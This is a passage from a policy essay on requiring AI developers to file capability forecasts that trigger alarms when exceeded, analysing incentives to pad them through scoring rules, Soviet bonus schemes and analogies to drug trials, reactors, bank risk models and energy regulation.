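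Forecasts are also more sensitive than results. A test score describes a model that already exists, while a forecast, with its dates and compute, gives a rival months of notice of the developer's plans. A rival state could use it to decide whether to speed up its own programme or when to try to steal the weights. Belfield hopes advance notice will help governments protect the training run, but it would also help spies if it reached them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes countries as having a growing stake in building the most capable systems, which they see as vital to their security. Governments that think this way will guard a forecast much as they guard plans for a new weapon.

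Commit and reveal could reduce this problem. The home government would hand over a hash of the forecast when training starts and the forecast itself after the model's release, when it is much less useful to a rival. The foreign government would then know that the forecast had been written by the time training started, and over several models it could judge whether the home government reported its surprises honestly. However, the foreign government would get no early warning, and handing over even a hash would reveal that a large run had begun.

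The home government could also pass on the alarm without sharing the forecast. The recipient would learn that a developer had badly underestimated a model, but not whether the model had scored 35% against a forecast of 20% or 85% against a forecast of 60%. It might then prepare for the wrong danger, or assume the worst and accelerate its own programme.

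## Why a developer might forecast loosely, and what could correct it

The easiest way for a developer to avoid ever reporting a surprise is to forecast 100% on every test, and the basic rule does not discourage this. The fifth premise, that developers have no strong reason to distort their forecasts, is therefore false unless something penalizes inflated forecasts.

### Pressures in both directions

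A surprise report could lead to an investigation, a delayed release, and questions about whether the company understands its own models. A high forecast makes these less likely and may also please investors. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that both companies called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to go public within the same fortnight. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report on a discussion among TechCrunch editors, summarises Kirsten Korosec's view that warnings about dangerous models also advertise ability, because people don't fear losing control of a weak model. Korosec thought many of the warnings were sincere, but that investors might still value a company more highly because of them. Another editor, Sean O'Kane, replied that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in hardly look like planned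 publicity. Like these warnings, a forecast of 90% on the hacking exercises could impress investors, whether or not the company meant it to.

A low forecast has advantages before the run. Under the *Certified Safe* scheme, an alarming prediction could lead the regulator to refuse approval or demand more security, and under OpenAI's own framework a forecast of Critical brings extra safeguards. A developer that predicts a modest model avoids these consequences and looks responsible. It is also more likely to have to report later, but it may accept that risk if it expects the government to be reluctant to interfere with a finished model.

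A wide forecast offers some of both advantages. The developer can give a median of 40%, which looks modest, and a 99% upper bound of 75%, which its model will almost certainly not exceed. A regulator that looks only at the median would not notice how loose the upper bound is.

### What company leaders have predicted in public

Company leaders' public predictions have tended to be slightly too optimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who overestimated it, and what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

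In March 2025, for example, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the prediction about seven months later and doubted that it had come true even inside Anthropic.

A bias like this would matter a good deal in a filed forecast. Suppose scores on the hacking exercises rise by three points a month, and a developer predicts that in six months they will reach a level that will take the industry twelve. The forecast is then 18 points too high, so the model could score much higher than its developer had reason to expect without triggering a report.

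But public statements may differ from internal forecasts. Leaders speak to investors, recruits and lawmakers, and they usually predict when AI in general will manage something, not what one model will score on one test. Their researchers may make more cautious forecasts, or may even underestimate a model, as OpenAI did with the unreleased model in the Hugging Face incident. Todd's scoring is a reason to expect inflated forecasts when a company writes for an outside audience, but it is weak evidence about the forecasts that engineers use.

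### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Statisticians have long known how to get honest forecasts from people who care only about what they are paid. The forecaster states a probability distribution, and a scoring rule sets a penalty based on that distribution and the outcome. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) calls the rule *proper* if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they really believe.

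The regulator has to score forecasts with an error measure that fits the quantity it asked for. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) compared two forecasters in a simulation of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew exactly how the price behaved forecast its true mean each day, while a pessimist always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error rewards forecasts of the median and the statistician had given the mean. A regulator that asks developers for "a forecast" and then picks an error measure could likewise rank a worse forecaster above a better one.

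For an alarm, the regulator wants an upper bound, *q*, that the result will stay below with a stated probability, τ. The rule for scoring this bound is the *quantile score*, also called the pinball score. When τ is 0.99, the developer pays 0.01*k* for every percentage point by which the bound exceeds the result, and 0.99*k* for every point by which the result exceeds the bound, where *k* is the amount of money that sets the scale. If the bound is 51.6%, the developer pays 0.1*k* for a result of 41.6% and 9.9*k* for a result of 61.6%.

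To see why honesty pays, suppose the developer raises its bound by a small amount. If the result is below the bound, the change costs it (1 − τ)*k* per point. If the result is above, the change saves it τ*k* per point. Let F(*q*) be the true chance that the result is at or below *q*. The cost and the saving balance when

(1 − τ) F(*q*) = τ (1 − F(*q*))

which simplifies to F(*q*) = τ. The best bound is the honest one, as Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, proves in a few lines for a slightly broader family of scores. Gneiting shows that every suitable score for a quantile has essentially this shape, though the regulator may stretch the scale so that a point counts for more at some levels than at others.

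This assumes that the developer minimises its average penalty. Kiefer warns that quantile scores may not get the true quantile from a risk-averse person. A cautious developer would probably set its bound too high, because the rare large penalties come from results above the bound.

Kiefer's remedy is a lottery for a single fixed prize. The regulator draws a random number between 0 and 100. If the number is above the developer's bound, the developer wins if its model scores no higher than that number. Otherwise, the developer has a 99% chance of winning, whatever the model scores. If the bound is too high, the developer sometimes gets the 99% chance when a bet on the score would have been safer. If the bound is too low, it sometimes has to bet on the score when that bet has less than a 99% chance of winning. Since the only outcomes are winning and losing, the developer's attitude to risk no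 longer matters.

### How the cost of reporting distorts the bound

The quantile score fails once the developer also loses something by having to report. Call that loss *V*. It includes any delay, extra security and embarrassment. The chance of a report is 1 − F(*q*), so the developer's expected cost is now

expected quantile score + *V* (1 − F(*q*))

Raising the bound slightly changes the first part by *k*(F(*q*) − τ) per point. It changes the second part by −*V*f(*q*), where f is the density, the height of the developer's true probability curve at *q*. The developer stops raising the bound when these add up to zero, which happens when

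F(*q*) = τ + (*V*/*k*) f(*q*)

The last term is positive whenever *V* is, so the developer always overstates its bound. In the running example, the developer's true beliefs are a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5. The table gives the developer's best bound when the required level is 99%.

| *V*/*k* | Best bound | True chance of a report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 51.6% | 1% |
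| 1 | 52.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 0.13% |
| 100 | 58.3% | 0.013% |

In the last row, a model that scored 58% would no longer trigger a report, although it beat the honest bound by more than six points.

Padding costs the developer little because the scoring rule for a 99% bound is designed to penalize overstatement lightly. Suppose a report would cost the company $100 million and *k* is $1 million. Raising the bound from 51.6% to 58.3% adds about $50,000 to the score the developer expects to pay, but saves it almost $1 million in expected reporting costs. To keep the padding under one percentage point, the regulator would need to set *k* at about $77 million. A developer with a bound of 52.6% whose model scored 65% would then owe about $950 million, on top of the cost of the report. It is hard to imagine a legislature imposing such a penalty for a forecasting error, or a company volunteering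 for it.

Gneiting's result allows the scale to be stretched, which would raise *k* over part of the range but leave *V* in the formula. Kiefer's lottery has the same limitation because the prize doesn't offset the cost of a report.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studies this kind of conflict. In one example, a mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and asks a weather forecaster who may be related to the hall's owner. An ordinary score can't guarantee an honest forecast. Boutilier proves that the payment must subtract whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. With that adjustment, an ordinary proper score works again.

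For a surprise report, the government would pay the developer *V* each time it had to report. This would cancel the cost of reporting, so the honest bound would again be best. But the government would be paying companies for misjudging their models, and it would need to know *V*. If it paid too much, developers would set their bounds too low to collect the money. Boutilier shows that partial knowledge limits the gain from misreporting to at most 2δ, if the decision maker can place each of the forecaster's stakes within a range of width δ. But if the government knew the cost of a report only to within $40 million, the possible gain would still be large compared with any likely score.

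Boutilier also finds that a forecaster who is free to refuse may need extra compensation to take part, but one the decision maker can compel does not. This favours a legal duty over a voluntary scheme.

The government can instead reduce *V*, which it partly controls. A confidential report that leads to another round of testing harms a developer much less than a public one that halts the release. The harsher the consequences of an alarm, the more the developer will pad its forecast to avoid one. A mild alarm may therefore do more good than a severe one that never goes off, although developers will still worry about what the extra tests might lead to.

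### What a track record can reveal

A developer that always pads its bounds should, in principle, acquire a suspicious record, but this takes far too long. Suppose one developer files honest 99% bounds and another secretly files 99.9% bounds, which in the running example means 55.5% instead of 51.6%. Over ten independent runs, the chance that no result exceeds the bounds is about 90% (0.99¹⁰) for the honest developer and 99% (0.999¹⁰) for the one that pads, so both records will usually be perfect.

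Ten clean results in a row are therefore only 1.1 times as likely under padding as under honesty. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 330 in a row, or 110 years at three large models a year.

A regulator checking the records would notice overconfidence much sooner. If the developer's true standard deviation were 10 but it claimed 5, there would be about a 73% chance that at least one of ten results exceeded its stated bound, compared with 10% for an honest developer. But a company that wants to avoid reports has no reason to understate its uncertainty on purpose.

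Counting many different measures gives the regulator more data, but also gives the developer more room to manipulate the record. Suppose the regulator checks that results exceed about 1% of all bounds. The developer can set a bound of 100% on every dangerous ability, which no result can exceed, and set careless bounds on an equal number of harmless ones, so that results exceed 2% of those. The overall rate is then 1%, and the developer passes the check.

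*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result that covers this case. It models regulation as a set of licences whose value to a company depends on the evidence from its tests. The regulator wants every licence to be unprofitable for companies that break the rules, and at least one to be worth having for each company that follows them. This is possible only if mixing two forbidden kinds of behaviour always gives another forbidden kind. A rule that results should exceed a developer's bounds about 1% of the time fails that condition, because rates of 0% and 2% are both forbidden but their average is allowed. The regulator would have to check dangerous abilities separately, which again leaves it with few forecasts.

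Forecasts can also be accurate on average and give the government very little information. A forecaster is *calibrated* if outcomes they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) imagine a place where each day's weather has an 80% chance of matching the day before. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who blurs these into 60% and 40% can pass the same calibration test while telling people less. Jain and Perchet show that an expert with a stake in the decision can gain by blurring forecasts.

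A developer might know that half of its models have a 2% chance of scoring above 50% on the hacking exercises and the other half have an 18% chance. If it files 10% for all of them, it will be right on average, but the government won't know which run to prepare for. Calibration also doesn't prove that the forecaster knows anything. According to *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), people can strategically pass this and many other standard tests without knowing anything about what generates the data. A proper score is better than a calibration test because an informative forecast gets a lower penalty over time than a flat 10%, but it doesn't remove *V*.

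### Medians and smaller runs

A regulator can learn more from a few runs if it asks for a median as well as an upper bound and scores both. The developer's duty to report depends only on the bound, so *V* gives the developer no reason to move the median.

Suppose the developer files an honest median of 40% and the padded bound of 58.3%. On a bell curve, these imply a standard deviation of about 7.9 points, but the true figure is 5. The regulator can compare the implied figure with how far the developer's past results fell from its medians. If the typical error over ten runs was 5 points, the developer's claim looks doubtful, because a true standard deviation of 7.9 would produce errors that small only about 5% of the time. This is much stronger evidence of padding than ten results below the bound.

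The median is also harder to distort. A developer may lower it to avoid scrutiny, but the score penalises this heavily. If each point taken off the median were worth 0.1*k* to the developer in reduced scrutiny, its best median would be 38.7%, only 1.3 points below the honest one. The same incentive would distort a 99% bound much more, because the penalty for overstating it by a point is never more than 0.01*k*.

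This comparison assumes that the spread of errors stays roughly the same from one model to the next. A developer could argue, perhaps correctly, that its new training method makes the next model harder to predict. The regulator could at least question that specific claim before the run.

Developers could also file forecasts for their smaller training runs, which are much more common. If the regulator scored 300 of these, the chance that no result exceeded honest 99% bounds would be about 5%, compared with 74% for looser 99.9% bounds. A perfect record would therefore suggest that the developer had set its bounds too loosely. A surprise in a small model is usually harmless, so the developer should lose little by reporting one, and its forecasts for those runs should be more honest.

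The developer can get around this remedy because it knows which runs are small. It can build a good reputation on those runs, then give an overly wide forecast for the one model that matters. The regulator could make this harder by requiring a single method for every run, including the formula that sets the forecast's width, and asking for an explanation of any departure from it. But small models may lack the dangerous ability altogether, in which case their results are little evidence of how well the developer can predict it.

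### Weitzman's bonus scheme and the ratchet effect

Soviet planners faced a similar problem. A factory manager knew better than the planners how much the factory could produce, and had reason to argue for a low target because the bonus depended on beating it. A reform that began in 1971 let factories choose their targets and tied the bonus to both the target and the result. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the mathematics in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976).

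The planners first set a tentative target and bonus. The factory could then choose a different target, and its planned bonus rose by β roubles for every unit it added. At the end of the period, it received α roubles for each unit above its chosen target and lost γ for each unit below. The scheme works if α < β < γ.

Suppose the tentative target is 100 units, the tentative bonus is 1,000 roubles, and α, β and γ are 7, 10 and 13. A manager who knows that the factory will make 110 units can choose that target and receive 1,100 roubles. Keeping the target at 100 gives 1,070, and so does raising it to 120, so the truth pays best. When output is uncertain, Weitzman shows that the manager should choose the target for which

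chance of meeting the target = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

With these numbers, that chance is one half, so the manager would state the median. If α is 0.01, β is 1 and γ is 1.01, the chance falls to 1%, and the manager would choose as the target the 99% upper bound that an alarm needs.

The bonus is a quantile score plus a payment of β for every unit produced. A country that wants more steel may be willing to pay this, but a government shouldn't pay developers for every extra point their models score on hacking exercises. Without the payment, only the quantile score is left, and a developer that dislikes reporting will pad its bound as before.

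Weitzman's advice on setting the coefficients is still useful. They should reflect the value to society of a unit promised in advance, the value of a unit delivered unexpectedly, and the harm from a shortfall. For AI, the government would compare the harm from each point of unexpected ability with the cost of preparing for a point that never arrives. It should ask for a 99% bound if the harm is 99 times the cost, and a 95% bound if the harm is 19 times the cost.

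Weitzman's paper describes a problem that arises over several periods but leaves it out of the analysis. Planners tend to base the next target on the last result, so a manager who does very well this year will face a harder target next year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, models this *ratchet effect* as a trade-off between higher rewards now and more ambitious targets later. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, had already begun to study how factories would respond over two periods if planners revised the tentative target based on past performance.

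If an AI regulator based each developer's margin on its past errors, it could create a ratchet. A developer whose errors had a standard deviation of 2 points would get a margin of under 5 points, while one with a standard deviation of 5 would get more than 11, so good forecasters would be more likely than poor ones to have to report a given improvement. A developer could keep its margin wide by sometimes forecasting far too high, which never triggers a report but adds to its measured error. One defence is to score the forecasts so that deliberate errors cost the developer money. Another is to fix the margin for several years, much as the Soviet reform set its coefficients for a five-year plan. Weitzman thought this made the problem considerably less acute.

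The evidence on how strongly people respond to ratchets is mixed. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in experiments where workers held back because they expected employers to raise requirements or cut pay. Labour-market competition almost eliminated these effects. According to *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, earlier tests could detect an effect where none existed.

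AI developers compete hard for customers, so they are unlikely to make their models worse to get an easier margin. But customers don't see the forecasts, so competition does little to discourage bad ones. Developers also can't switch to a more lenient regulator without moving the training run or giving up the market.

### Charging for a high forecast

Weitzman's planners attached a price to the target, and a regulator could do the same for the bound by making the developer pay more as it rises. If each extra point costs the developer an amount *s*, its best choice becomes

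F(*q*) = τ − *s*/*k* + (*V*/*k*) f(*q*)

The charge cancels the incentive to pad if *s* equals *V*f(*q*) at the honest bound. In the running example, with a reporting cost of $100 million, that charge is about $530,000 per point. The regulator can't calculate it exactly without knowing *V* and the developer's true beliefs, but even a rough charge would reduce the padding.

Instead of charging a fee, the regulator could require each developer to provide security and outside testing suited to a model as capable as its bound allows. A company that filed 90% to avoid reporting would then have to guard its model as though it might score 90%. This seems the most practical correction, because even a company that still pads its forecast ends up better prepared for a strong model. The added expense would only roughly match the amount of padding, since security requirements rise in large steps. Raising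 a bound from 55% to 58% may cost nothing, while raising it from 59% to 61% costs a great deal. If the requirements cost more than the padding saves, developers will file bounds that are too low, and the government will get more false alarms.

### Defaults and outside estimates

Some developers will file no forecast, or file one too vague to use. The regulator could give them the same default as for abilities that nobody forecast, which is the previous model's score plus a fixed margin. If the previous model scored 25% and the margin were ten points, any score above 35% would trigger a report. A developer that expected 40% would have an 84% chance of having to report, so it would have good reason to file a usable forecast.

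A developer that expected only 20% would have an honest bound of 31.6%, so it would do better to stay silent and accept the default of 35%. Unless the regulator penalises silence in some other way, no developer will accept an alarm level below the default. The default should therefore be strict, particularly for dangerous abilities.

The regulator can also limit padding by commissioning an outside estimate and setting the alarm at the lower of the two bounds. If a developer filed 90% and the outside bound was 63%, the alarm would be set at 63%, and the developer would gain nothing from the higher figure.

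When the outside bound is lower than the developer's honest one, it alone determines whether the developer must report. The developer can no longer affect *V* by raising its own forecast, so its best choice under the ordinary quantile score is to forecast honestly. When the outside bound is higher, the developer can still inflate its forecast, but it has no reason to go above the outside bound.

How much this helps depends on the outsiders' accuracy. Suppose they also expect a score of 40%, but with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly Apollo's typical error. Their 99% bound would then be 63.3%. That would catch gross padding, but it would not restrain even the developer with the strongest incentive in the earlier table, which wanted to file only 58.3%.

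Outsiders who expect too little cause the opposite problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in its survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against a result of 40.7%) but 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. If outsiders were also 20 points too low in the running example, they would expect 20% and set a bound of 43.3%. An honest developer that expected 40% would then have about a one-in-four chance of having to report a result that hadn't surprised it.

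Such errors may be common. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, predicted in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Todd also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, for the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier. Todd blames these misses partly on doubt about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, which led to forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Developers with early results from their next models would have had less reason to doubt this.

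Reports could at least state which bound the result exceeded. If a model exceeded the outsiders' bound but not the developer's, the government would know that the public was unprepared but the developer apparently wasn't. If it exceeded both, the developer had misjudged its model too. Outsiders would also forecast more accurately if they could see the planned compute and the small models' results, as embedded assessors might.

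## Other fields where the reporting party's own prediction sets the alarm

Regulators in several older fields judge organisations against their own predictions. Drug sponsors, reactor operators, banks and energy networks write forecasts that later determine whether they must report something, hold more capital or lose money. Governments apply a looser version of the idea to disease outbreaks.

### Drug trials

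The *sponsor* of a drug trial, usually the company developing the drug, keeps a list, called the *reference safety information*, of the side effects it expects. According to CCMO, the Dutch authority for medical research on people, the list is either a separate section of the brochure for the trial's doctors or the side-effects section of the drug's official description. When a patient has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, the sponsor checks whether the medical term for it is on the list. If it isn't, the reaction is unexpected and the sponsor must report it urgently. *Safety reporting*, a guide from the Norwegian research network NorCRIN, lists a deadline of seven days for fatal or life-threatening reactions, with another eight for follow-up information, and 15 days for the rest.

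The sponsor decides what it expects, but the law defines "serious". British government guidance, *Clinical trials for medicines*, counts reactions that cause death, threaten life or require hospitalisation, among others. A reaction therefore needs an urgent report only if it is both serious by that definition and missing from the sponsor's list of expected reactions. A similar rule for AI would require an urgent report of a surprising score at hacking but not at chess. It would also share a weakness of the drug rule, under which a serious reaction on the list usually doesn't lead to an urgent report. American rules do require one if a listed reaction becomes more frequent by a clinically important amount.

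A sponsor could avoid most urgent reports by listing every reaction it can imagine, much as a developer could forecast 100% on every test. Regulators therefore restrict what can go on the list. The Clinical Trial Facilitation Group (2013), which represented the EU's national regulators, described it as a list of the adverse reactions observed so far. Under the more explicit American rules, a reaction still counts as unexpected if the brochure mentions it only as typical of that class of drugs, or as something the drug's chemistry might cause, and not as something that has happened with this drug. In 2017 the European group tightened its advice, so that a serious reaction should normally have occurred more than once before a sponsor lists it.

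EU rules apply the version of the list in force when the reaction occurred, so a sponsor can't avoid reporting a patient's heart attack by adding heart attacks to the list afterward. The sponsor can update the list during a trial, but CCMO explains that only reactions on the *approved* list are exempt from urgent reporting. These restrictions suggest that regulators saw padded lists as a problem, though they don't show how common such lists were.

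If a regulator applied the "observed" rule to AI, a developer could call an ability expected only if an earlier model had already shown it. If the best previous model had scored 25% on the hacking exercises, a forecast of 90% would not exempt the developer from reporting a higher score. But developers intend each new model to be better than the last, whereas a drug doesn't get stronger from one patient to the next. Almost every frontier model would therefore trigger a report unless the regulator allowed for normal progress, as the default does by adding a fixed margin to the previous score.

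### Reactor cores

Every year or two, a nuclear reactor's operator shuts it down to replace part of the fuel. Beforehand, engineers calculate how the new core will behave, including its *reactivity*. If each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the one before, reactivity is (*k* − 1)/*k*. It is zero when the chain reaction is steady and positive when it is growing. In a common type of reactor, operators dissolve boron in the cooling water to absorb neutrons. If holding the reaction steady takes more boron than calculated, the core is more reactive than predicted.

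ISO's *Reload startup physics tests for pressurized water reactors* (2018) covers the tests after each refuelling. A core passes when the results agree with the predictions "within predetermined test criteria". The tests are meant to confirm that the rebuilt core matches its design, according to a standard from ANSI, the American standards body. They might reveal, for example, that workers had put a fuel assembly in the wrong place.

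The comparison continues once the reactor is running. NRC's *GTST AP1000-B12-3.1.2* (2015), a template by the US nuclear regulator for one reactor design, calls for comparing core reactivity with "predicted values". In the standard American specifications for this type of reactor, the measured figure must stay within one percentage point of reactivity of the prediction. If the gap is larger, the operator has seven days to re-examine the core design and safety analysis, decide whether the core is still acceptable and set any restrictions it needs. If it can't, it must shut the reactor down within six hours. The NRC explains that a plant's technical specifications require the Commission's approval and then become part of its operating licence, so operators can't widen the margin on their own.

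Early in a fuel cycle, operators may adjust the predicted values to match their measurements, but only after the core has passed its first check against the original calculation. This resembles the rule suggested earlier for AI developers, who could update a forecast during training but would still be accountable for the original.

A reactor core that is much less reactive than predicted triggers the same review as one that is much more reactive, because an error in either direction means that the safety calculations may not describe the actual core. A two-sided alarm also removes the reason to pad a forecast. Suppose the AI developer that honestly expects 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, must report any score more than 11.6 points above or below its forecast. If it files 40%, it has a 2% chance of having to report. If it files 50%, the permitted range becomes 38.4% to 61.6%, and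 the chance rises to 37% because the model will often score below 38.4%. A stronger dislike of reporting therefore gives the developer more reason to file its true expectation.

This is simpler than the scoring rules and payments in the previous section, but it has drawbacks. The regulator has to choose the margin, and a developer that is honestly unsure can't protect itself by filing a wider range. If its true standard deviation were 10 points, it would have to report about a quarter of the time. The government would also receive reports about disappointing models. A developer whose model was heading for 65% might stop trying to improve the score once it reached 50%, so someone else would still need to repeat the test.

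Reactor engineers can work with such a narrow margin because they understand the physics well and each core resembles the last. Among AI forecasts, only forecasts of loss are nearly as precise.

### Bank trading risk

Every day, large banks make the kind of forecast that an AI alarm would need. *Value-at-risk* at the 99% level is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, the current international standard, a day when the loss exceeds this figure is an *exception*. Accurate forecasts should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, roughly a year.

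The number of exceptions affects how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses. The supervisor multiplies the requirement from the bank's own model by a factor that depends on the count:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

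In the red zone, the supervisor can also forbid the bank to use its model. A separate test applies to individual trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, must use a standard formula instead of the bank's model.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains the choice of three zones. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of models whose "99%" forecasts cover only 97% of days. Moving the cut-off to seven would reduce the first error to 1.4% but raise the second to 37.5%. No single cut-off keeps both errors low, even with 250 results, so a bank in the amber zone can present more information about its model.

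Supervisors have closed several loopholes that an AI regulator would also face. A bank must provide a year of test results before its supervisor approves the model, and must document and explain each exception. If it can't produce the forecast or the result for a given day, that day counts as an exception. Supervisors also compare the daily profits and losses implied by each trading desk's risk model with figures from the pricing models behind the bank's reported results. If the two differ too much, the desk can't use its risk model to set capital. This is much like asking whether an AI developer does its own planning with the forecast it filed.

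Banks can also make a forecast look better by changing the result they compare it with. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson's *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* reports that most banks tested their models on profits that included fees, commissions and revenue from trading during the day. Fee income can offset a trading loss and hide an exception. The current standard excludes fees and commissions. It also counts exceptions in two ways, once using actual trading results and once as though the bank had kept the previous evening's positions, and uses the higher count.

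All this gives researchers far more evidence about forecasting behaviour than exists for AI, including evidence of errors in both directions. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) studied 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks and found two exceptions, when accurate forecasts would have produced about 74. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%. They attributed this partly to extreme caution and partly to banks underestimating how far losses in one business offset gains in another.

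Fear of the multiplier can't fully explain why the Canadian banks padded their forecasts despite the expense. The highest multiplier is only a third above the lowest, as it was under the rules at the time, so a bank that overstated its risk by half would need more capital than an honest bank in the red zone. The multiplier did nothing to discourage padding, because it starts to rise only at five exceptions and has no penalty for having too few.

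Other banks have erred in the opposite direction by underreporting their risk, which reduces the capital they need immediately but may bring a penalty later if their supervisor notices (*Banks Next Top Model*, 2022). In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its own risk forecasts substantially more often in the next quarter. In a first draft from 2014, Begley and colleagues estimated that this happened three times as often after equity fell by one standard deviation. Underreporting was most frequent when the whole financial system was under strain, and at banks with large trading operations. An earlier version of the paper, *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, concludes that banks' risk figures become "least informative precisely when they matter the most".

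More exceptions might only mean that markets had become more volatile than the banks' models assumed. Begley and colleagues therefore also used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting risk changes abruptly, which strengthens the case that banks underreported to save capital.

These findings apply to the idea of requiring AI developers to match their security to the capabilities their forecasts allow for. Such a rule would make high forecasts expensive, as capital requirements do for banks. Developers short of money or rushing to release a model would then have the strongest reason to forecast too low. The government would find out when the model exceeded the forecast, but by then the developer would have trained it with too little security.

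### Energy companies' cost forecasts

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, tried to make honest forecasting profitable. It limits what gas and electricity network companies can charge, partly based on what they expect to spend. A company that persuades Ofgem to allow £110 million and then spends £100 million keeps part of the difference, so it gains from a high forecast.

Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework Consultation* (2018) describes the scheme meant to prevent this, the Information Quality Incentive. Ofgem compared each company's forecast with its own estimate of efficient costs. A company that forecast lower costs kept a larger share of any savings and received a better up-front payment. If the forecast was too high, the payment became a penalty. Like Weitzman's bonus scheme, the incentive was meant to make a company's expected profit highest when it filed the forecast it believed.

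*British Gas Trading Limited*, a ruling by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, shows how the payments worked for local electricity networks. The allowance was a weighted average, with 75% of the weight on Ofgem's estimate and 25% on the company's forecast. Suppose a company and Ofgem both expect costs of £100 million, and the company spends that amount. Without the up-front payment, the company would have gained £3.4 million by forecasting £130 million. With the payment, it would have lost £0.6 million by forecasting £130 million and earned £1.7 million by forecasting honestly.

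The companies still forecast too high. In the price control that began in 2013, gas distribution companies' forecasts were over 20% above what they were on course to spend. In the electricity distribution price control that began in 2015, the gap was 15% for companies whose plans Ofgem had not approved early. Ofgem estimated that more accurate forecasts would have earned these electricity companies roughly £100 million more, 25% above what they expected from the incentives.

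Padding may not explain the whole gap. In *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), Ofgem acknowledged that companies may have found real savings, and prices rose more slowly than anyone had assumed. But Ofgem found it very hard to conclude that the scheme had led companies to reveal their best estimates.

One reason may be that companies earned so little for accurate forecasts. In the example from the ruling, a company that forecast £110 million instead of £100 million gave up only £0.2 million. In one of Ofgem's own examples, a gas company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million lost only £0.3 million of its reward through the error. Ofgem also suspected that managers disliked risk, and that some cared more about beating their targets than about maximising profit.

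The more serious flaw was that Ofgem's estimate depended partly on what the companies told it. Suppose the forecast of £110 million also led Ofgem to raise its own estimate from £100 million to £102 million. Under the payment table in the ruling, the company would then gain about £2.7 million, £1 million more than it would have earned with an honest forecast. A small influence on the regulator was therefore worth much more than the reward for accuracy.

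Ofgem also changed the scheme after the companies had filed. It had planned to reward only electricity companies whose forecasts were below its own estimate, but after its final adjustments none of them qualified. It then moved the break-even point to 2.9% above its estimate. Ofgem estimated that the smaller penalties cost customers about £290 million. British Gas Trading, an energy supplier, argued on appeal that the change couldn't improve forecasts already filed and would lead companies to expect leniency next time. Ofgem replied that it restored the original aim of rewarding companies that provided better information. British Gas Trading's objection would also apply to a regulator that relaxed an AI developer's margin after a surprising result.

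In 2019 Ofgem decided not to keep the scheme in that form for the next round of gas and transmission price controls. *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) gives the main reason, which is that the scheme works only if the regulator's view of costs is independent of the company's. Ofgem also thought it too complex and often misunderstood. Under the replacement, companies would keep a larger share of savings on costs that Ofgem could estimate confidently from independent evidence, such as past spending or competitive tenders. The working figures were 50% for those costs and 15% for the rest. A separate Business Plan Incentive would reward good plans and penalise poor ones, partly on cost.

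Ofgem still uses that incentive, according to its *RIIO-3 Final Determinations overview* (2025). Oxera, an economics consultancy, reports in *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations* that six of eight companies earned a reward in the latest round. Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline spending companies requested, so it still doesn't accept their figures as they stand.

An AI regulator would be in a weaker position than Ofgem, which could at least compare several similar companies and look up their past spending. It could copy Ofgem's replacement scheme by attaching large rewards or penalties only to forecasts of things that outsiders can estimate well themselves. These would probably include scores on knowledge tests but not on hacking exercises.

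### Outbreaks of disease

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country in the world. When a state detects a possible health emergency on its territory, it must answer four questions:

- is the public health impact serious?
- is the event unusual or unexpected?
- is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

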